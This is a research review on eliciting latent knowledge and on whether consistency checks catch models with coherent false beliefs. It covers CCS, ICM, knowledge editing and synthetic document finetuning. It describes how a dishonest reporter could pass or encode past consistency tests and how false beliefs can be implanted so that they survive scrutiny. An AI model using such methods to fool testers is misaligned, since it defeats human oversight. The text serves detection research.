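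Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator has to explain this by either tampering or a diamond that really is safe, two events that a person finds equally unlikely. Across all the plans with X, it therefore reports each event about 25% of the time, but both together less than 1% of the time. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports the two events as independent, so a tester could penalise any reporter whose answers treat them as mutually exclusive.

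A dishonest reporter could also learn to pass this test. It could start from the human simulator's answers, find where they would show a telltale correlation, and adjust them to cancel it. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where the human model of the world is wrong. It could get that information from a model only slightly better than the human one, and this might take far less computation than translating the predictor's model.

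Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of consistency checks allows some strategy of this kind, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They think choosing between consistent stories also requires something else, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. They call the argument far from conclusive, since some check might make honesty the easiest way to pass.

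They considered other ways to use consistency:

- **Counting predictors.** A human simulator needs only the video, so it would give sensible answers with many different predictors, whereas a direct translator works like a dictionary for one of them. Developers could penalise reporters that work with many. But a human simulator could check that it is attached to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise.
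- **Filling in the reporter from a few facts.** Developers could specify only that a diamond is some arrangement of particles that is rare, hard and sparkly, and search for a classifier that fits. Everything else people know about diamonds would then serve as a check. This requires a family of classifiers that leaves out the human simulator, and it isn't clear that one exists.
- **Asking why the answers are consistent.** A diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is usually still there after eleven. A direct translator's answers respect this because the predictor's own workings do. A human simulator's answers respect it because the simulator searches for a consistent explanation.

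Christiano and colleagues were most excited about the last of these, though they had no precise definition of a "reason" for consistency. The idea resembles Lewis's distinction between independent witnesses and witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several proposals used consistency in ways the original report hadn't.

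Some proposals would reward the reporter when a second AI can use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter could then pass on information in code, by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Consistency rules make such a code harder to use, because each invented answer has to fit the others. But the code is still possible, because some questions have no bearing on any others, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Testers can leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but when tampering is plausible, the video doesn't settle whether it happened, so a dishonest reporter can choose that answer freely too.

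Another idea is to penalise answers that change abruptly between nearly identical situations. Suppose the thief's screen goes up a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports theft nine times and then reports that all is well, although the tenth attempt barely differs from the ninth. The penalty only works if similar activations represent similar situations. If the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, inserting a "not" barely changes the activations but reverses what they represent.

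A third idea is to intervene on the predictor's activations. The tester picks a question, makes the smallest change to the activations that reverses the reporter's answer, reruns the rest of the computation, and checks whether the other answers still make sense. This test fails for a reporter that reads one fixed part of the activations and interprets any change there as a coded instruction to describe a different situation. The smallest change is then a change to that part, and the resulting answers will pass all the consistency tests.

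The Alignment Research Center also rejected the idea of training many reporters and keeping those that agree. If human simulators are easier to learn, most reporters will be human simulators and will agree with each other. Christiano and colleagues had suggested using several reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering, but that helps only if at least one reporter detects the tampering.

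### How many rivals does the truth have?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, has a four-step reply that doesn't rely on coherence alone to single out the truth.

1. A network that predicts text benefits from tracking whether the text is true, because true statements tend to follow other true statements. Networks often store useful features in a simple form, such as a single direction in their activations.
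2. Few features behave as truth does. It is often useful to track whether a claim is true and whether people would call it true. It is rarely useful to track whether Bill Gates in particular would.
3. Researchers could list these features by running a search like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those they have already found.
4. They would then only have to choose from a short list. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and choosing among 1,024 takes ten.

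Burns also suggests how researchers might tell a very capable model's own beliefs from its representation of what people would say. They could look at questions that no human can answer and pick the feature that gives confident answers. A feature for what people would say should give probabilities close to 50% on these questions, whereas one for the model's own beliefs might give probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

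This is a good answer to the theorems about the CCS loss, because they cover every possible probe, while a trained network may use only a few of them. It also makes the human simulator less of a threat, since a real network might store the truth and human opinion in equally simple forms, even though a worst-case network might make the truth much harder to extract than human opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the second step. They argue that a model would predict internet text better if it represented superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these sets would satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge, so the researchers expect methods with additional rules to remain vulnerable.

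The number of rivals may matter less than this exchange suggests, since twenty bits of information are enough to pick out one candidate from a million. It matters more whether the candidates differ on facts the tester already knows. Testers can easily rule out an astrologer's beliefs, which conflict with such facts, but not the beliefs of well-informed people, which match the truth wherever testers can check. Burns's suggestion about confidence deals with this second candidate, as long as well-informed people are unsure where they are ignorant. A candidate could still pass both tests if it were right about everything the tester can check and confidently wrong about something else.

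A coherently corrupted model has false beliefs that are consistent with each other. Even a perfect method for choosing among the rival coherent answers would, like a perfect probe, only recover those beliefs.

### Labels that predict one another

Burns later worked on internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that looks for a richer kind of coherence (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). ICM starts with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that a model can best predict from one another.

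To score a set of labels, they show the model all the claims but one, with their labels, and read off the probability it gives to the remaining label. They do this for each claim in turn, add up the logarithms, and subtract the number of contradictions:

score = α × Σ log P(label of claim *i* | claim *i* and all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The first part is the mutual predictability of the labels, weighted by α, which usually starts at 50. If four labels all follow a rule the model recognises, it might give each of them a probability of 90%, and the logarithms add up to 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels follow no rule and the model can do no better than 50% on each, the total is 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.8.

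The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. These rules exclude the trivial solution of labeling everything "true", which would make every label easy to predict.

With thousands of claims, nobody can try every set of labels, so the method searches step by step.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
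2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two claims involved and keep the best one.
4. Keep the result if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount *d*, keep the result anyway with probability e^(−d/T). T starts at 10 and shrinks, so the search becomes stricter over time.

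Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the labels it had produced. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the task is to choose which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless.

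| Task | CCS probe | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels are the correct labels for the first two tasks and crowd workers' judgments for Alpaca. On a further task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM and training on the correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%.

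The TruthfulQA result is the most direct evidence about the human simulator. If the most coherent labels had matched what an ordinary person believes, ICM would have picked the misconceptions. It mostly picked the right answers, which supports Burns's view. However, the people who wrote the benchmark knew the right answers, so a feature representing what well-informed people say would have scored just as well.

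Logical rules contributed less than mutual predictability. Without the rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but the search on Alpaca almost always ended in the trivial solution. Wen and colleagues attribute their success mainly to mutual predictability, which they suspect enforces subtle consistencies that simple rules can't express.

Wen and colleagues got a less reassuring result from another control, in which they randomly corrupted correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on these labels did worse than models trained on ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of correctness. If so, ICM's mistakes aren't random but follow the model's own misconceptions, as we would expect from a coherent corruption.

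They also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it understands the task. A shorter account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

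### Where the right answers come from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to the model, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that, when some correct labels are available, choosing between sets of answers by their coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee if the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. The information that guides these methods toward the truth is therefore already in the pretrained model.

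By the same reasoning, maximising coherence should fail for a corrupted model. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability to a world where cakes bake at 450°F and 2% to one where they bake at 350°F. Suppose also that, given either world, the model is 99% certain of each of the four answers about cakes that fit that world. The joint probability is then about 94% for the four false answers and about 2% for the four true ones, so maximising coherence selects the false answers.

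ICM uses a slightly different quantity, which is how well each answer can be predicted from all the others. In this example, any three of the true answers predict the fourth with a probability of about 99%, and so do any three of the false ones, so mutual predictability barely distinguishes the two sets. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have long worried about circularity in this kind of mutual support.

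Real models don't follow their examples so completely. When Wen and colleagues started the search with all the labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately, because the search gradually corrected the labels. The model's existing knowledge evidently guided these corrections. In a model with coherent false beliefs, the same process would move the labels towards those beliefs.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, give a similar warning about simpler techniques that share some ingredients with ICM. They see no strong reason to expect these to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because the techniques may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. They also found that training on correct labels improved more than these techniques did when the training set grew from about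 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Larger training runs on correct labels probably teach a model new things, which training on its own labels can't do.

### Tests on less convenient data

Most benchmarks favor these methods because truth is usually the most salient feature, the training data contain similar numbers of true and false claims, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages one at a time.

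They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on the two sizes of Llama 3.1 that Wen and colleagues had used. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. In bootstrapped prompting, a model repeatedly relabels the examples using its own previous labels. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it was about as accurate as ICM and took much less compute.

**Salient features other than truth.** The first task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt included a professor's preference for a randomly chosen answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The size of the effect seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model. Cluster normalisation, Laurito and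 colleagues' proposed fix for CCS, did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's preference.

A more natural test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where a statement's accuracy was unrelated to its political leaning. Although the question in the prompt was whether each statement was factually correct, all but one type of method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

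Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from sequences that downloaded and ran malware. Guessing would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 50% of the time. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples did so more than 75% of the time. Performance was low even with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as answer length.

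Results on maths problems were less clear. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA much worse, as we would expect from normalisation. Training only on incorrect solutions should have made them worse too, but they performed as well as before or better.

**Questions without an answer.** The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths claims. An ideal method would approach 100%, and one that treated both kinds of claim alike would get 50%. None of the methods they evaluated reached 60%, even though some separated right from wrong maths solutions well.

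CCS had partly learned to distinguish maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up treating a coherent set of opinions as fact, classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are easy to predict from one another because they all follow a single political outlook.

This result also seems to make Burns's confidence test harder to apply. He proposed recognising a feature that represents human opinion by its uncertainty on questions people can't answer. But the methods here gave confident scores to claims that Canavan and colleagues chose because nobody could objectively label them right or wrong.

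### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies that come close to Burns's plan. The first was to combine many candidate predictors in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. They took 128 or 256 directions in the activations, either random ones or the main directions found by PCA, and added them to a group one by one, reversing any that disagreed with the group on more than half of the examples. On the PolitiFact statements, only the combinations of PCA directions followed accuracy more than political leaning. On a set of news comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but most methods, including these combinations, tracked general toxicity at least as closely.

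The second remedy was to add labels for an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. These labels are anchors and could supply the few bits that Burns's plan requires. A probe trained only on the easy labels gave the best result on the malware task when the data were unbalanced, ranking the sequences correctly 87% of the time with the larger Llama model. With the smaller model, its accuracy was only 67%, less than the 75% that CCS could reach with balanced data. Training a probe on both the easy labels and the CCS loss didn't reliably solve the problems either.

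The closest match to Burns's plan was a combination that weighted each candidate direction by how well it did on the easy task. This also helped only sometimes. It was a weak version of the plan because it blended candidates rather than choosing one. If one of 256 directions ranked the easy statements correctly 90% of the time and the rest did no better than chance, the formula would give it only about 18% of the total weight. Canavan and colleagues also did not first select candidates that behaved consistently, so the candidates may not have included the truth.

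Burns suspects that current models may represent only something like what people would call true, and that more capable models will have a separate feature for their own view. Failures on two fairly small models don't refute this, but they do show that selecting the truth with a few easy labels is much harder in practice than one would expect from counting bits, and that a tester might not notice a failure. Canavan and colleagues could measure these errors only because they had the right answers, which the intended users of such methods would lack.

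Even if selection by easy labels worked perfectly, it would not rule out the human simulator. People can label only the questions they know the answers to, and the human simulator answers those correctly too, so it would score as well as the direct translator no matter how many easy labels the tester added.

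## Can false beliefs that hold together be put into a real model?

So far the coherently corrupted model has been hypothetical. Researchers can test whether a real one is possible by giving a trained model a false belief and checking whether its related beliefs change to match. Some do this for practical reasons, such as replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with harmless errors.

Researchers can put a false belief into a model by editing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to change a chosen fact. They can also train the model further on documents that treat the false claim as true. Editing mostly produces isolated false beliefs, while training on documents can come much closer to producing ones that hold together.

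### Editing one fact at a time

Editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "Paris Saint-Germain". They change a model's weights so that it gives a new object for the same subject and relation. Researchers used to judge an edit by asking the model for the new fact in several wordings and checking that unrelated facts hadn't changed.

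Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that this ignores what follows from the new fact. If Messi plays for Inter Miami, he is in a different league and probably lives in a different country. They called these changes ripple effects and built a set of 5,000 edits to test for them. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

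Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the ripple effects. Larger models did better, and edits to famous subjects caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best.

Newer editing methods do much better on some of these tests but hardly better on others. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for the editing method MEMIT and for AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT, on 100 edits to well-known subjects.

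| Test | What should hold after the edit to Prince | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe | 19% | 21% |
| Composition with the new object | Carminowe's profession is the profession of one of Prince's siblings | 26% | 48% |
| Composition through another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 0% | 0% |
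| Aliases | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 13% | 100% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 7% | 100% |
| Specificity | Prince still has the same mother | 22% | 60% |

Logical generalisation and the two composition tests are cross-question checks, and AlphaEdit fails them more often than it passes. A tester who knew nothing about Prince's family could often catch such an edit by asking a few related questions. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weight-editing methods score below 50% on average on ripple-effect tests. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to improve on this by using logical rules to find the other facts that must change with the edited one.

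AlphaEdit's design suggests why it changes a fact but not the beliefs that follow from it. It looks for the layer where the model seems to store the fact, and treats part of that layer as a look-up table in which the activations for the subject retrieve the object. It then changes what those activations retrieve, but restricts the change so that it barely affects how the model processes a large sample of Wikipedia text. This protects the model's other knowledge, which may include beliefs that should change along with the fact. For example, an edit might change a cake's baking temperature from 350°F to 450°F but leave the Celsius answer the same, which is the isolated corruption described earlier.

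Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a false world several paragraphs long, broke it into single-sentence claims, and used AlphaEdit to edit models to accept every one. The edited models still did badly on almost all the tests. They often picked up one aspect of the false claim without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

Part of the trouble was that the claims were hard to link. An edit to "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't specify which amendment, but adding that context muddles the activations AlphaEdit works with. One model received edits saying that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, but when told to answer from common sense, it correctly replied that they had rejected it.

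### Documents from a false world

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) doesn't require anyone to choose which weights to change. It is further training on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used this procedure:

1. Write a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, and summarise it as a list of key facts.
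2. For each key fact, have a language model think of kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks.
3. Have it turn each kind into more specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
4. Have it criticise and revise the documents to make them more realistic and more consistent.
5. Train the target model on the results, usually 40,000 documents, as if they were part of its original training text.

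The model learns from these documents by predicting each next word. If they only repeated one sentence, it could learn that sentence and nothing else. But an oven manual, a recipe and an interview with a pastry chef mention the baking temperature in different words and for different reasons. They also state many of its consequences, such as a darker crust, so the model doesn't have to infer every one. A model that treats 450°F as a fact about cakes will predict all of these documents better.

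An experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Plain paraphrases of the description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when they asked about its indirect consequences.

Agreement among the documents also matters. In Wang and colleagues' work, the revision step at first seemed to strengthen belief a great deal. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never seen the description of the false world, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with the description and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. It made no difference whether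 the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing.

Models don't seem to screen such documents very carefully for truth. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that reported false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the claims were false. The average rate of belief in the claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6% for a large version of Qwen3.5. However, the models identified the claims as false when the same documents were in their prompt.

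Slocum and colleagues also put warnings at the top of their documents, but these weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. Instructions to *pretend* had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to act as if the claim were true, and then removed the instructions, the model didn't believe the claim.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared assertion with storytelling in *Knowingly Wrong*, using false versions of 12 facts and the model Qwen3.6-27B. For one version of the training data, they told a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world where it was true and what had followed from it. Training on the coherent story produced deeper belief.

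For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story also led to fewer misaligned (harmful or otherwise worrying) answers to unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that misalignment arises when a model asserts things it still represents as false. If so, making a false belief coherent also reduces the misalignment that might have alerted a tester.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough behavioural tests of SDF, implanting 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with as many ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing up the subject in unrelated conversations. They grouped the facts by plausibility.

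| Group | Facts | Example | Use in practical tasks | Under scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less reliable | Often fragile |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | High | Mostly kept |
| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | High | Mostly kept |
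| Events after the training data ended | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed | High | Mostly kept |

High scores in the last group are weaker evidence that SDF worked, because the unmodified model often favoured the false version too. The researchers had chosen surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version, in which nothing much happened, was a natural guess. The unmodified model also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on these events, compared with about a fifth after SDF.

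Slocum and colleagues asked the unmodified model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer, and measured the probability it gave the false one. Across all 24 facts, this probability predicted how well SDF would work, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

They used three kinds of test to find out how far a belief had spread:

- **Practical tasks.** The model might have to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a baking recipe.
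- **Causal consequences.** Without mentioning the false fact, a question might ask about heat safety in commercial bakeries.
- **Rough estimates.** The model might have to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

SDF models used the false facts in all three. One model, for example, was trained on documents about an invented psychological effect that draws traders towards prices in Fibonacci ratios. It built the effect into a trading program and recommended neuroscience courses for a finance degree, citing the effect's invented discoverer. A model that believed in inverse-cube gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

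Models that had only read the false claim in a prompt also used it widely in these tests. Wide use of a claim is therefore not enough to show that a model believes it, since the model may just be following its instructions.

Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out responses it found ambiguous. In the practical tasks, they told the judge to count a response that mixed the two worlds as ambiguous unless its most important parts clearly favoured one. A consistency check might find contradictions in those ambiguous responses. The scores therefore show how often a model's responses fitted the false world among those the judge could assign to one world, and may overstate how well the model's beliefs fitted together.

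### Do the beliefs survive scrutiny?

Slocum and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of their beliefs by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected the SDF models but made the prompted models much less likely to repeat the false claim. When asked to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible.

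In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet debated each model for four turns, pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused. The SDF models mostly stuck to the false fact and often tried to win the argument with supporting details from the false world. The prompted models often abandoned it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained with a hybrid method, which prepares them to believe facts stated in their prompts, also abandoned the false fact more easily than ordinary SDF models.

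One debate was about the Kansas amendment, which failed with 59% voting against it. The model believed it had passed by 52% to 48%, and its opponent argued that such a narrow result couldn't have led immediately to a strict abortion ban. The model replied that the ban already existed and the courts had been blocking it. This answer makes sense, and a narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment, so the opponent hadn't found a contradiction.

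A model can keep a false belief without being consistent, however. In a further test, the researchers gave the models facts about the outside world that did conflict with the false belief. The SDF models kept the belief, often with a vague answer that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. A tester who compares the answers can still record a contradiction, whether or not the model's output mentions it.

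New evidence changed the models' beliefs much more easily than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed description of the real world, belief in the false facts fell substantially. But when the search returned the false description, the unmodified model shifted similarly toward the false facts, so these models may simply trust search results.

Slocum and colleagues also gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of thinking before it answered questions about six of the false facts. They told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether anything contradicted it. More thinking made almost no difference, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it acknowledged that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still chose 450°F. The possible-worlds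 argument allows a model to believe both that 450°F is correct and that people commonly recommend 350°F.

This test is modest by current standards, since reasoning models now often think for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models of the time hadn't been trained to question their own deeply held beliefs, which might change. But they didn't find that greater ability protected a model. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the false facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand made no difference either.

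The models may also have been only playing along. To test this, the researchers created situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For the subtle facts and the earlier events, a model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than an SDF model did. This is some evidence that SDF had changed what the model believed and not just the role it was playing.

Only some of these tests are consistency checks. In the tests of tasks, consequences and estimates, the judge had descriptions of both worlds, so it didn't need to compare the model's answers with each other. A tester without those descriptions could use the same questions as cross-question checks, for example by comparing the estimated life of an oven with the stated baking temperature. In the debate, a second model checks the first for consistency, and the longer reasoning includes a check by the model of its own consistency.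 Asking for a critique becomes a consistency check if the tester compares the critique with the model's direct answers.

### The exception of gravity

The false belief about gravity failed that comparison. After SDF on inverse-cube gravity, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the inverse-cube law in a physics problem but recognised the true description when they showed it descriptions of the real and false worlds and asked which was right.

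A tester who knows no physics could catch this model, because it endorses a law in one answer and rejects it in another. The model would have seemed to sincerely believe in cubic gravity if it had been asked only the direct questions.

Beliefs about gravity may be hard to corrupt because gravity is connected to so much else. Suppose a model believes that gravity follows an inverse-cube law but keeps its other beliefs about the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. Under the true law, gravity at that distance is 60² = 3,600 times weaker than at the surface, which gives a month of about 27 days. Under the false law, it would be 60³ = 216,000 times weaker, and the Moon would take √60 (nearly eight) times as long to orbit, or about 211 days. To remain consistent, the model would have to change its beliefs about the Moon's distance, the strength of gravity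 on the ground, the laws of motion or the length of a month.

Slocum and colleagues anticipated this kind of difficulty. Their descriptions of false worlds include background and supporting explanations, partly to settle questions such as whether inverse-cube gravity would change the length of the year, but that wasn't enough in this case. They did implant the belief that Jedek, a small language of the Malay Peninsula, lost its last speaker in 2022, and very little else depends on that.

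Another possible explanation, besides the number of connections, is that a model has read the correct law of gravity many times, which makes it harder for contradictory documents to change the model's belief. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

### When the target moves and its consequences don't

A smaller study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, looked for signs of beliefs spreading in the activations of two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used SDF to implant three false claims: incorrect instructions for baking cakes, that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and that the answer to a sum depends on a person's location.

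For each claim, the study compared four kinds of statement: the target claim, 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, their negations, and 20 unrelated controls. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet would make it somewhat more likely that schools had updated their science curricula. A linear probe trained on correctly labelled translations scored each statement between 0 and 1. The table gives the average scores before and after SDF.

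| Claim and model | Target | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Sums, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Cakes, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Sums, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

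The target statement's score rose every time. In the 3B model, the scores of its consequences rose too, but so did some unrelated statements' scores change. In the 8B model, the scores of unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but those of the consequences also rose less. For cakes, the target's score rose by 0.38, while the average score of its consequences fell by 0.02.

These consequences are only likely, so a coherent model needn't be certain of them. It should still raise them somewhat. For a target R and a consequence B,

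P(B) = P(R) × P(B given R) + P(not R) × P(B given not R).

If training changes only P(R), the change in P(B) should equal the change in P(R) times the difference between the two conditional probabilities. In the 3B model, the cake claim rose by 0.53 and its consequences rose by 0.27, which suggests a difference of about 0.5. With the same difference, the consequences in the 8B model should have risen by about 0.19.

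The negation rule gave a similar result. In a coherent model, the average scores of the consequences and their negations would add up to 1. In the 8B model, they added up to 0.87, 0.97 and 0.98 on the three subjects before training, and to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.88 after. SDF apparently made this model less coherent on all three, which should make the corruption easier for a consistency check to find.

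The probe's scores may not be good measures of belief, however, because the invented dwarf planet scored 0.85 or higher before the models were given any documents about it. Both models are small, there were only 20 statements of each kind, and all three claims come from the group that is hardest to implant. A larger model or a more plausible claim might give a different result.

The study also found that SDF blurred the distinction between true and false statements in general. In the 8B model, the gap between the average scores of simple true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75. A change of subject may therefore be enough to cause the effect, even without false claims.

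Confident beliefs weren't especially stable, either. Among the related statements, very low scores tended to rise the most and very high scores tended to fall the most, while the unrelated statements showed no such pattern.

### From single facts to a system of beliefs

Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied isolated facts. Each fact came with a few paragraphs of supporting detail, so an SDF model acquired a small group of connected beliefs, such as the traders' habits, the research that supposedly revealed them, and the hedge fund that profited. In one experiment they put 20 false facts on unrelated subjects into the same model. These sets of beliefs are far smaller and less connected than the invented encyclopedia in *SynthWorlds*, where thousands of false pages refer to one another.

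Some research from 2026 moves towards larger systems of belief. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations. This changed their answers to direct political questions and to broader questions about their worldview, with smaller effects on more distant subjects. It also affected a practical task that measured gender bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a whole specification of how a model should behave. Two models given identical later training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

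Political outlooks and specifications are connected systems, but they consist largely of values, so a tester can't simply mark them true or false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues, implanted false factual claims, but only separate ones. None of these experiments gave a model a large body of connected factual errors and then searched it for contradictions.

The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. A larger false system would connect to more of the model's true beliefs, as inverse-cube gravity does, and each connection could reveal a contradiction. But the system could also explain away conflicts that a single false fact would leave unresolved.

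Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 on documents for each fact, so a hundred connected claims would cost roughly $8,000. Working out which true beliefs the documents had to replace would be harder, because the writers would have to find the contradictions before the testers did.

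## Do consistent errors arise without anyone planting them?

Models also pick up false beliefs from ordinary training, without anyone planting them. Web text repeats many popular misconceptions, and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of the same mistake is much like one trained on synthetic documents about very hot ovens. The mistake may be a single wrong answer that the model always repeats, or part of a group of false beliefs that fit together.

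### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model keeps giving it when asked the same question many times. They sampled fifteen answers to each question, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. An error counted as self-consistent only if all fifteen answers meant the same as the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word.

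Consistent errors aren't rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions.

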